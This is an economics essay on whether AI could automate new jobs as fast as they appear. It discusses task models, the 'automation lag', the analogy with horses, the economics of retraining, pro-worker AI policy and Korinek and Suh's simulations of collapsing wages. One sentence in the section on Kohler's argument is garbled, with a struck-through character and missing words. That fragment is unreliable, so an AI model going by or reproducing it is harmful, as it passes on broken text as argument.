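# Can AI Automate New Work as Fast as It Appears?

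## The argument that new jobs would be automated too

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Over the past two centuries it has taken over most farm labour and a good part of craft and clerical work. It has not left most people without jobs, because new kinds of work appeared and people moved into them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the old question of whether this will continue, since a machine that could learn almost any work might take the new jobs along with the old ones. Economists call a loss of jobs to machines technological unemployment, and they disagree about whether AI could make it permanent.

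Suppose that a telephone company replaces a clerk with an automated answering system, and she retrains as a cybersecurity analyst, protecting an organisation's computers from intruders. The US Census Bureau added that job title to its list of occupations in 2018, as Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* Telephone companies have automated jobs before. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the monopoly that ran the US telephone network, installed mechanical switches in one city after another, and the number of local operators in those cities fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade.

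Economists describe such changes in terms of tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. These effects do not necessarily balance. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee who does the new task of overseeing them.

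A new task is one that was not previously part of production, whether a person or a machine performs it first. "New work" means only the new tasks that people do. Historical studies measure it by the job titles that enter the Census list for the first time, and the Bureau adds a title only when enough workers report it. The list would therefore not include a new task that machines performed from the first day, which limits how much we can infer from the historical record about a future with more capable machines.

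People who worry about machines taking jobs are often accused of the lump-of-labour fallacy. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891 for the mistaken belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever one worker does is lost to the others. The modern argument against this belief is that higher productivity gives consumers more to spend, and their wants have no limit, so there will always be more work. Autor and colleagues think this reasoning is weaker than it looks, because demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, stays constant. In the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. The argument about AI is compatible with Schloss's point that the amount of work is not fixed, because it requires only that the extra work can go to machines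 if they do it more cheaply.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. New tasks keep appearing in the economy. The evidence is historical, above all the titles that the Census Bureau has added decade by decade.
2. People kept their jobs in the past because machines could not do the new tasks. Economic models make this condition precise, and the history of new occupations offers a partial test of it.
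3. An AI system with a general automation capability can learn a new task from data or practice. A general automation capability is the ability of one system to learn almost any task, including unfamiliar ones, at or below the cost of a person. Experiments that give AI unfamiliar problems bear on this premise.
4. Firms gain by supplying that data or practice soon after the task appears. The place to look is the market in which AI developers buy human examples and simulated workplaces for their systems to practise in.
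5. The automation lag therefore shrinks until people gain little from moving. The automation lag is the time between a task's first appearance in the economy and the point at which machines do most of it. Workplace surveys and the short histories of jobs that AI itself created give the first direct readings.

If all five hold, new work no longer offsets displacement. The clerk retrains, but the system that automated her old job learns the new one while she is still paying for the course.

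The weak version of this conclusion is that the lag between a task's appearance and its automation gets shorter, and the strong version is that it falls to zero. Suppose 100 new tasks appear every year and people do each one for 20 years before it is automated. Once the total levels off, people will be doing 2,000 of these tasks at any time. If the lag fell to two years, they would be doing 200, or still 2,000 if new tasks appeared ten times as fast. If the lag fell to zero, they would be doing none of them, no matter how many appeared.

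The sum counts tasks and leaves out how many hours each one takes and what it pays, but it still shows that the weak version does not by itself lead to the conclusion. Even with a shorter lag, there can be plenty of human work if AI also speeds up the creation of new tasks, and economists have built formal models of how automation and task creation interact. A short lag does directly reduce the return on retraining. A worker who needs two years to learn a task that machines will take over after three has one year to earn back the cost.

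### Wiener, Leontief and the horses

The worry is older than AI. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener compared two industrial revolutions. The first had devalued the human arm, since no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Wiener expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first revolution, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". In this passage Wiener considers only competition over existing work, so he does not answer the objection that many new jobs appeared afterwards.

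Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, addressed that objection in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), again using the example of telephone operators. Handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand operators thirty years earlier, but only a few dozen by 1979. He compared this to tractors replacing horses, but argued that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and so could choose shorter hours and income support.

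Leontief developed the economic comparison further in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He rejected the claim that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another, calling it as invalid as the same claim about horses. He argued that lower wages would only delay the replacement of workers by machines, much as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, because machines can keep improving without limit but wages cannot keep falling. His one exception was creative imagination, though he added that only a few outstanding people ever have theirs widely recognised.

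The forecast did badly over the following decades. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has mostly stayed far below that level since. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists who built the idea of new work into the task models, offered an explanation in *The race between machines and humans*, a column for the policy site VoxEU. They argued that machines continually take over old tasks while new and more complex tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than machines would, even if machines are better at everything. They replied to Leontief that horses had no such advantage in new tasks.

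*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that horses did move into new work, more than once. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The steam engine took over one of the horse's tasks and created others. The internal combustion engine, after decades of improvement, could do nearly all of them, and by 1960 the US horse population had fallen 85 per cent from its peak. Horses were as adaptable in 1920 as they had been in 1850, but the machines had become more general.

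The essay also explains why comparative advantage did not save the animals from being replaced. Say a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre that the tractor would otherwise plough, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer sells the horse. Comparative advantage determines how to divide tasks among the workers a farmer keeps, but not whether each is worth keeping.

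It is unclear how well the example of horses carries over to people. Tractors made horse feed cheaper (the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930), and the essay's author conceded in the comments that AI might lower the cost of living far more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. That would let people get by on lower pay. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He writes that the conclusion follows at once if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, but that this assumption is "doing all the work", and that tractors replaced horses in several steps rather than one. His objection is a good one, and it means the argument depends mainly on its third premise, that one system can learn almost anything.

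### Kohler's answer: who learns faster

Kevin Kohler's essay *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* addresses Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply that people have an advantage in tasks that are new and complex. Kohler considers novelty and complexity separately. He argues that complexity gives people no lasting advantage, because the human brain can represent only so much while AI models keep growing. He adds that employers will compare the results they get for their money from people and from AI, so neither has to be perfect.

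Novelty is the more serious obstacle to automating new work. AI systems have needed large amounts of human data to imitate, and a task that appeared last month has hardly any. As long as AI needs such data, people can do new tasks first, produce the data as they work, and move on to other new tasks before AI learns to do these.

Kohler argues that whether the lag persists depends on the kind of intelligence AI has. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the ability to use accumulated skills and knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason and solve unfamiliar problems without relying on what one already knows. Kohler rated the language models of the GPT-4 period high on the first and low on the second, a judgement that applies only to those models. He concludes that once an AI has fluid intelligence at or above the human level and costs no more than a person, it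 learns the new task at least as quickly as the displaced worker does, and the lag "falls to zero". On this strong version of the argument, Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply applies only to the machines we have had so far.

The distinction affects how to interpret test results. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience. Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 per cent of the time. All the tasks come from established occupations, so the score is strong evidence about existing jobs but doesn't show how quickly the same model would learn a new one.

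I̶t seems to me

rge two different things, this claim that the lag falls to zero: the time an AI needs to learn a task, and the time firms need to put it to work. The automation lag covers both, since it runs until machines do most of the task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that draws on more than 100 experts, list several things that slow adoption even when capabilities advance quickly, among them organisational friction, the work of connecting new systems to old ones, and cost. An AI could learn a task in an afternoon and still wait two years for a hospital to change its procedures.

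Some tasks may also stay with people however well machines learn. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do?* describes "preference limits", where customers want a human to provide the service, and "moral limits", where a decision may call for a person's own moral judgement. Horses similarly kept a few jobs, in racing and pony rides. In a comment under *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kohler appears to accept that jobs reserved for people exist and that labour's share of income would not reach zero, but he doubts that everyone could move into such jobs.

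The weak version can come true long before AI matches human fluid intelligence. Even if a system needs a thousand examples to learn what a person learns from five, a firm that pays for the thousand examples in the first month may still shorten the lag by years. The firm also pays only once, because it can copy the trained system, while it has to train workers one at a time. The strong version therefore depends mainly on how AI learns and the weak one on what firms will pay for, so evidence against the strong version is no reason to doubt the weak one.

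### Where economists disagree

RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* argues that retraining worked because each past technology left some tasks that still needed a person, but general-purpose AI and humanoid robots can perform the new tasks too. Economists disagree about this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some expect modest effects with little change in total employment, while others argue that AI able to outperform people at nearly all tasks would significantly reduce wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

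Tawil finds much the same disagreements, over how fast AI will progress and be adopted and how strong job creation will be. He places the economist Anton Korinek and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among those who doubt that new jobs will make up for the losses. He counts David Autor as a conditional optimist, someone who thinks large-scale job creation is possible but not the likely default.

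The most important question here is whether AI will generate new labour-intensive tasks at scale, which Bengio and colleagues say "remains uncertain". They write that some evidence suggests automation goes better for workers when such tasks accompany it. Researchers have studied the jobs AI might remove more than the jobs its adoption is creating.

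## Economic theory: how long a new task stays with people

Early task-based models of automation assumed a fixed list of tasks, with machines taking over more and more of them. This implied that workers' share of national income would only ever fall and that people would crowd into an ever narrower range of work. Autor and colleagues point out that the labour share has instead risen in some decades and fallen in others, and that people now do a wider variety of work than before. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) changed the models to let new tasks join the list. Much of the later research on new work builds on this version, and the automation lag can be derived from it in a few lines of algebra.

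### The model

Every task in the economy can be represented as a point on a line, with the oldest and simplest on the left and the newest and most complex on the right. The tasks in use at any moment run from N − 1 to N. When someone invents a new task, N goes up, so the new task joins at the right end and the oldest drops out at the left. For instance, when hospitals moved from X-ray film to digital scans, running an image archive replaced filing film.

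Machines can do every task up to another point on the line, I, and only people can do the tasks between I and N. Research into automation pushes I to the right. Firms sometimes use a person for a task a machine could do, because the person is cheaper, but in the simplest case they use machines wherever they can.

If customers also spend the same amount on each task, income divides in proportion to the number of tasks, and

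labour share = N − I

If N is 10 and I is 9.4, the tasks in use run from 9 to 10. Machines do those from 9 to 9.4 and people do the rest, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. If automation advances and I rises to 9.5, their share falls to 50 per cent. New tasks that raise N to 10.1 bring it back to 60 per cent. In fuller versions of the model, spending differs from task to task, so the labour share no longer equals N − I, but it still rises as N rises and falls as I rises.

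Wages can hold steady or rise even when workers' share of income falls. Automation takes tasks away from people, which pushes wages down, but it also makes production cheaper, and the extra spending raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Wages fall if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, because this frees up little extra spending. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) conclude that automation always lowers the labour share and may lower demand for labour even while productivity rises, whereas new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage always raise both.

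### Why cheap labour could slow automation

So far nothing in the model explains why N should keep up with I. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that researchers can work on either automating an existing task or devising a new one, and they choose whichever is more profitable.

Suppose a warehouse robot costs $25 an hour and does the work of one person. At a wage of $30, an engineer who builds such robots has plenty of customers. Then a wave of automation puts many people out of work, the wage drops to $22, and warehouses stop ordering robots. Meanwhile, a new service that needs people, such as visiting households to advise them on their energy bills, becomes profitable at $22 when it was not at $30. The lower wage discourages the next round of automation and encourages new tasks, so N catches up with I. The same happens if wages rise more slowly than productivity, because labour still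 becomes cheaper relative to what it produces.

Economists describe this as a self-correcting force, but it works only under certain conditions. In the 2018 model, machines eventually do every task if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Otherwise, automation and task creation can continue at about the same pace indefinitely, keeping N − I roughly constant.

After a temporary shock, such as a lucky run of automating inventions, the gap between I and N returns to its old width. But if automating a task becomes permanently easier compared with inventing one, the gap settles at a narrower width and the labour share stays lower. A general-purpose AI would be a permanent change of this kind, since it would make nearly every kind of automation easier at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo write in their summary of the model for MIT that there is "no guarantee" that the force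 is powerful enough.

### The assumption that people are better at what is new

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people's productivity relative to machines increases along the line, so people have a comparative advantage in the newest tasks. They also place every new task to the right of I at first, so no machine can do it until researchers do separate work to automate it. This fairly described most machines in 2018. An engineer who had built a welding robot still had to start almost from scratch to build one that could sort parcels.

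Premise 3 of the argument, that one AI system can learn almost any task at or below the cost of a person, contradicts both assumptions. If the system can learn the new task, nobody has to invent a separate machine for it, and if it costs no more than a person, firms have no reason to prefer people just because the task is new.

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks many people assume, without noticing, that humans will be best placed to do the new work that technology creates. In remarks reported by HRM Online, an Australian human-resources magazine, he calls this the superiority myth. Technological progress does create more work, he says, but people may not be the best placed to do it, because "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". Satellite navigation, for example, made human drivers better at their jobs, but it will also make driverless cars better at driving.

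Susskind also has a historical reason for distrusting the assumption that people are better at new tasks. Economists used to think that computers could take over only routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that this distinction has collapsed, and he prefers to assume that machines will encroach on human tasks "gradually, unpredictably, but relentlessly". The assumption about new tasks could fail in the same way. However, the failure of one distinction between human and machine tasks does not show that every other will fail.

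Some recent models keep the assumption. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how skills are passed on when machines do the work that novices used to learn from. To study task creation, it adds a block of new tasks that machines cannot do. Novices are more productive in these tasks than they are in ordinary tasks, and more productive than machines are in the tasks that machines can do. Under these assumptions, experienced workers necessarily give all the new tasks to novices. The result helps estimate how much new tasks could benefit novices, but not whether novices would get them.

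Without the assumption, the outcome depends on how quickly machines learn. If they can do a new task more cheaply than people from its first day, every increase in N brings an equal increase in I. Inventors keep creating tasks and output keeps rising, but the gap N − I never widens. The self-correcting force also fails, because although a fall in the wage makes people cheaper, a firm gains from designing a task around cheap labour only while people remain cheaper than the machine. Korinek, Restrepo and others have modelled wages in such an economy.

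If machines need time to learn each new task, the original model still holds in a modified form. People have the advantage in new tasks only temporarily, and how long it lasts determines how much work they have.

### From the model to a number of years

Suppose that new tasks appear at a steady rate g, and that automation advances at the same rate, so the gap between I and N stays constant. A task that someone invents today sits at N. Machines take it over when I has moved that far, a distance of N − I, which takes (N − I)/g years. So

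automation lag = (N − I) / g

and, turning it round,

N − I = g × automation lag

The share of tasks that people hold equals the rate of task creation multiplied by the number of years each task stays with them. The earlier example of 100 new tasks a year used the same calculation.

The following figures are invented, and no study has measured them. Take an economy with 5,000 tasks, where 100 new ones appear every year and replace the 100 oldest. If the lag is 30 years, people hold 3,000 tasks, or 60 per cent. I chose

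 the numbers to land near reality: labour's share of GDP in North America in 2020 was 60.5 per cent, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. If the lag falls to 3 years, people hold 300 tasks, or 6 per cent.

To bring them back to 3,000, inventors would have to create 1,000 new tasks a year, which is ten times as many as before and a fifth of all the tasks in the economy. At that rate the economy would replace its whole list of tasks every 5 years instead of every 50. It is hard to picture hospitals and building firms reorganising that often. But the difficulty of reorganising also slows automation, so an economy in which machines take over new tasks within three years might well adopt new tasks quickly too. This calculation does not show whether automation or the adoption of new tasks would speed up more.

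The move from a 30-year lag to a 3-year lag would be the painful part. Suppose it takes ten years. In that time 1,000 new tasks appear and the number that people do falls by 2,700, so machines must take over 3,700 tasks, or 370 a year compared with 100 a year before. Afterwards the rate returns to 100. Counts of the tasks created and automated each year would be the same at a lag of 3 years as at a lag of 30, even though people do ten times as many tasks at the longer lag. Telling the two apart requires following individual tasks to see how long people keep doing them.

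The figures are based on equal spending on every task. If customers cannot easily substitute one task for another, spending shifts towards tasks that machines have not made cheap, and people could earn much more than 6 per cent of income from their 300 tasks. How much more depends on what they could charge.

A short lag would also make new work harder to see in official statistics. Acemoglu and colleagues date the job title "data scientist" to 2008, and US statistical agencies recognised the occupation in 2018. By 2024 it employed 246,000 people, with median earnings of $113,000 a year. If machines had taken over most of the work three years after the title appeared, they would have been doing it for seven years before the agencies gave it a category.

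### When retraining pays

Even if inventors created ten times as many tasks, shortening the lag from 30 years to three would change people's lives. Each year, machines would take over one in three of the tasks people do, instead of one in thirty. There might be work for everyone, but people would have to learn new work every few years, and someone would have to pay for the training.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the clerk who wants to become a cybersecurity analyst must pay $20,000 for a course, and the new job pays $6,000 a year more than she could earn without it. She recovers the cost in 3.3 years. If the job lasts 30 years, she comes out $160,000 ahead, ignoring interest. If it lasts 3 years, she loses $2,000. If the course takes a year and machines take over the task three years after she enrols, she has only two years of higher pay and loses $8,000, before counting any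 wages she gave up to study. In either of these last two cases she is right not to enrol, even if employers are advertising thousands of analyst jobs when she decides.

Markets would respond to some extent. If few people retrain, analysts become scarce and their pay goes up. The clerk would need a raise of $10,000 a year instead of $6,000 to break even over two years. But higher pay for analysts also gives employers a stronger reason to automate the job, which shortens the lag again. If a government paid half the fee, the clerk would gain from a job lasting three years. The course would still cost $20,000 and raise earnings by only $18,000, so the taxpayer would bear the loss.

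Competition from other workers also shortens the period of higher pay. Autor and colleagues find that new kinds of work pay a premium that shrinks as more people learn to do them, so a raise of $6,000 in the first year is unlikely to last thirty years even if machines never do the job. They also find that younger workers are more likely than older ones to do new work. One likely reason is that a 25-year-old has forty years to recover the cost of training, while a 60-year-old has perhaps five. A lag of three years would remove that difference, since neither would have more than three years.

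Whether a task is worth learning depends on how the lag compares with the time and money needed to learn it. If the course cost $2,000 and took a month, a three-year job would be well worth training for. AI might itself make courses cheaper and shorter, which is the best reason to think people could cope with a short lag. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish skills, broad abilities such as analytical reasoning and leadership, from expertise, the know-how for a specific task. New technology can quickly destroy the value of a particular kind of expertise, while broad skills tend to keep their value. A short lag would therefore give workers a reason to choose general education over courses for a single occupation.

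### Can AI be steered towards new tasks?

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people choose whether research goes into raising I or raising N, so a society could choose differently. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make that case for "pro-worker AI", their term for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Acemoglu and colleagues class only technologies that create new tasks as "unambiguously pro-worker". Their examples are Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling, which required electricians to learn things that nobody had needed to know before. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician work faster, but her pay can fall if cabling becomes cheap enough as a result, so they class its effect on workers as ambiguous. A robot that installs cable makes her expertise obsolete. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once needed a blood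 sample and a laboratory, which is good for the technician but may not be good for the people who used to do the work.

They illustrate the choice with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives step-by-step instructions to people with no training, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Another advises trained mechanics on difficult faults. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to compete with. All three could use similar technology, and airlines and developers decide which gets built.

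Acemoglu and colleagues think that collaboration is often easier to achieve than automation. A machine that replaces a person has to be right nearly all the time, while a tool that helps an expert can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because the expert catches them. This is a good reason to expect helpful tools to arrive first, but a weaker reason to expect the tasks to stay with people, because the expert's advantage shrinks as the machine makes fewer mistakes.

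Mechanics use the spacecraft tool to practise simulated repairs until they get them right, and a developer could put an AI system through the same exercises. The need for manual work would protect mechanics until robots were dexterous enough, but office workers who learned from a similar tool would have no such protection. A simulator that helps people learn a new task faster can do the same for AI, so steering can raise the rate at which new tasks appear and also shorten the lag before they are automated. Whether it pays a developer to train an AI on the simulator depends on what it costs to teach an AI a task.

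Firms may have little reason to choose the pro-worker tool. Acemoglu and colleagues give several explanations. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a firm depends on their knowledge, and managers can capture that extra pay by making the workers replaceable, even if the machine that can replace them lowers overall productivity. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many AI researchers see a machine that surpasses people at everything as the highest goal.

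Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, add an explanation that doesn't depend on ill will or ideology. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings in wages, while most of the lost spending falls on other firms. In an invented example, a town has ten firms, each with one worker who earns $50,000 a year and spends it equally among the ten. A machine that replaces a worker costs $30,000 a year. The example assumes that replaced workers find no other jobs and that the money spent on machines leaves the town. If one firm buys a machine, it saves $20,000 and loses $5,000 in sales, so it gains by buying. If all ten do, each saves $20,000 but loses $50,000 in sales. A single firm that owned the whole town would keep its workers, because all the lost sales would be its own.

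In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competition and better AI both increase excess automation. The only remedy that works is a tax on automation; retraining, lower wages and a universal basic income do not eliminate the excess. This complicates the case for stronger competition policy, which Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. They mean competition among the companies that develop AI, which might bring a wider range of tools to market, but in this model more competition among the firms that use those tools would increase excess automation.

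Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, so their model shows what firms would do if new tasks failed to keep up. It gives no independent reason to expect new tasks to fall behind, but it does undermine the hope that firms would notice the problem and stop on their own.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the proposal for a different reason in *wtf is pro worker ai*. Expertise commands a high price partly because few people have it, so a technology that spreads ability widely tends to lower that price. By this standard, universal schooling would have had mixed effects on workers because it removed the premium that literate people once earned, yet hardly anyone calls schooling bad for workers. Gans adds that no one can reliably predict which category a tool will fall into. Before governments favour some kinds of AI over others, he wants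 economists to identify what the market is pricing wrongly, as they did with pollution. Two possible answers are the loss of customers that Falk and Tsoukalas describe and the extra pay that managers try to capture, though it is hard to say how large either effect is.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up Gans's point about prediction. It argues that new kinds of jobs often appear only after a technology has spread, so a policy that aims at particular jobs may lock in today's ideas about work. One of its examples is satellite navigation, which helped launch ride-hailing, a result that nobody planning for the good of taxi drivers would have foreseen. But the same example supports Susskind. Acemoglu and colleagues note that driverless taxi services are now spreading across US cities and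 could put ride-hailing drivers out of work. Satellite navigation helped create that work without any policy directing it, and machines began to take it over less than two decades later.

The argument for steering also depends on the lag. Building a tool that creates a new human task can take years, and the developer recovers the cost only while people do the task, just as the clerk recovers the cost of her course only while she has the job. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may see little point in pro-worker tools if they expect AGI, technology able to do all the work people can do, within a few years. They think AGI is distant, and that even people who disagree should prepare for several possible futures instead of betting on one.

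Most of their nine policy proposals would affect which tools developers build. For example, they would tax labour and software more equally, because the US tax code now taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for automating. They would also use the government's buying power, since public insurance programmes pay for 43 per cent of US health spending and public money covers 92 per cent of school spending.

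Firms increasingly train AI on recordings of their employees' best work, and Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers some ownership of the expertise those recordings capture. Workers in a new occupation could then refuse to supply examples or charge for them, which would delay automation or at least ensure they were paid for speeding it up. This right would protect them only until AI could learn the task without human examples, such as by practising in a simulator.

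## Economic theory: wages when every task can be automated

Models of a race between automation and new tasks assume that machines cannot do new tasks at first. Economists have since dropped this assumption and modelled what happens to wages once AGI can do all the work that people can do. One approach is to treat seemingly new tasks as not really new.

### Are new tasks really new?

Anton Korinek, one of Tawil's doubters, takes this route with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which divides work into "atomistic" tasks, steps so basic that they never change. Teaching economics is a single entry in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation does, but it breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions, reading their faces and much else. On this view, innovation only recombines old steps. Korinek and Suh split the seemingly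 new task of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, into seven steps that people did long before chatbots existed: deciding what output you want, drafting a prompt, entering it, reading the result, evaluating it, deciding whether to try again, and sharing the result.

David Autor and Neil Thompson take the opposite view in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They write that new occupations "aren't simply remixes of existing jobs" but bring new domains of expertise. Their examples include web designer, an occupation US statistical agencies did not recognise before 1990, and social media manager, which they did not recognise before 2005. Autor and Thompson call the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy", by analogy with the lump-of-labour fallacy.

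Korinek and Suh's claim is hard to refute because it is close to true by definition. Any job that a person can do must consist of things that a human brain can do, and the brain's basic functions are far older than the web. The claim does set a limit, since no future job for people can require more than a human brain can do. But an AI that is good at every step of a job may still do the whole job badly. If it gets each of the seven steps right 95 per cent of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it gets the whole sequence right only about 70 per cent of the time. And a person who can do all seven steps still has to learn which prompts work and, if the output is a contract, some law.

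Not all of Autor and Thompson's examples are new kinds of expertise. Data science combined statistics and programming in a way that few people had mastered. But their list also includes the sommelier, an occupation the agencies did not recognise before 2010, although restaurants had employed wine waiters for generations. The date of official recognition is therefore a poor guide to when the expertise first appeared.

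Both claims can be right, just as a cook can invent a dish from familiar ingredients and other cooks still have to learn it. For wages, it matters more whether people or AI learn the new expertise first. Autor and Thompson give good reasons to think that new expertise will keep appearing, which is premise 1 of the argument, but people may not be the ones who learn it. They point out that modern AI picks up skills from examples, without anyone spelling out the rules. They also recall that in chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine briefly beat either alone, until better programs made the human partner useless, so the new expertise of playing on such a team did not last.

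Autor and Thompson caution that new expertise usually benefits people other than those who lost their old work, and that it may appear too slowly to make up for the losses. Few displaced factory workers became programmers, for example. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

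Korinek and Suh rank the steps by complexity, measured by the compute (computing resources) a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal. People can do all the steps, but at any moment machines can do only those up to some level of complexity, which rises exponentially as chips and algorithms improve.

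As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, A is overall productivity, K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, with both in the same units, so that one machine does as much as one worker on any step open to it. Φ is the share of steps that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one step makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, which means that the steps depend on each other, as a car factory with plenty of engines still cannot sell cars without wheels. With σ at 0.5 the formula shortens to

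Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

Imagine an economy with 100 steps, 100 workers and 100 machines. When machines can do 30 of the steps, firms put about 3.3 machines on each of those and 1.4 workers on each of the other 70. The human steps hold up production, so workers are worth more than machines. When machines can do 50 steps, every step gets two workers or two machines, and the advantage is gone. If machines can do 60, firms move some workers back to steps that machines can also do, because otherwise the human steps would be overstaffed. From then on a worker earns exactly what a machine earns. In general, labour stops being scarce when

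Φ = K / (K + L)

The next table follows the same economy as automation advances, with A set to 1.

| Share of steps machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 94% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Wages rise at first because automation puts idle machines to use, which makes the remaining human steps more valuable. They fall later because workers crowd into fewer and fewer of those steps. The wage starts and ends at what a worker produces without any machines. More capital makes the peak higher and the drop steeper. When Korinek and Suh give each worker ten machines and set σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the steps, then fall by about 85 per cent. Two centuries of rising wages during automation are therefore weak evidence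 that wages will keep rising, because they would also have risen on the way to a peak.

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of machines. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, and the extra machines make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and the result depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit.

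If it has none, some steps always remain beyond machines, and wages depend on how fast machines take over the rest. With the parameter values from their simulations, Korinek and Suh's long-run formula implies that wages keep rising if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining steps each year, and collapse if they take over more. At 18 per cent a year, a step stays with people for another five and a half years on average. That boundary is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the same formula has wages growing by up to 18 per cent a year, far faster than in any rich country today. But it shows that wages can collapse when the automation lag is short, even if the lag never reaches zero.

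If human work has a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Each starts with workers receiving 66 per cent of income and machines able to do 61 per cent of the steps.

| Scenario | Steps that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
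| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year figures come from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI would take between 5 and 20 years. In the simulation's units, the wage starts at 1.40 and is 0.50 after the collapse, a cut of almost two thirds, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. Wages can fall even without full automation. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that they may decline if automation "proceeds too quickly", even if some work always remains.

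The paper dates from March 2024. Anton Korinek's UVA Darden page lists working papers up to September 2025 but no later version of this one. It remains a common reference point. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, cites it as one of the benchmarks for the company's extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030.

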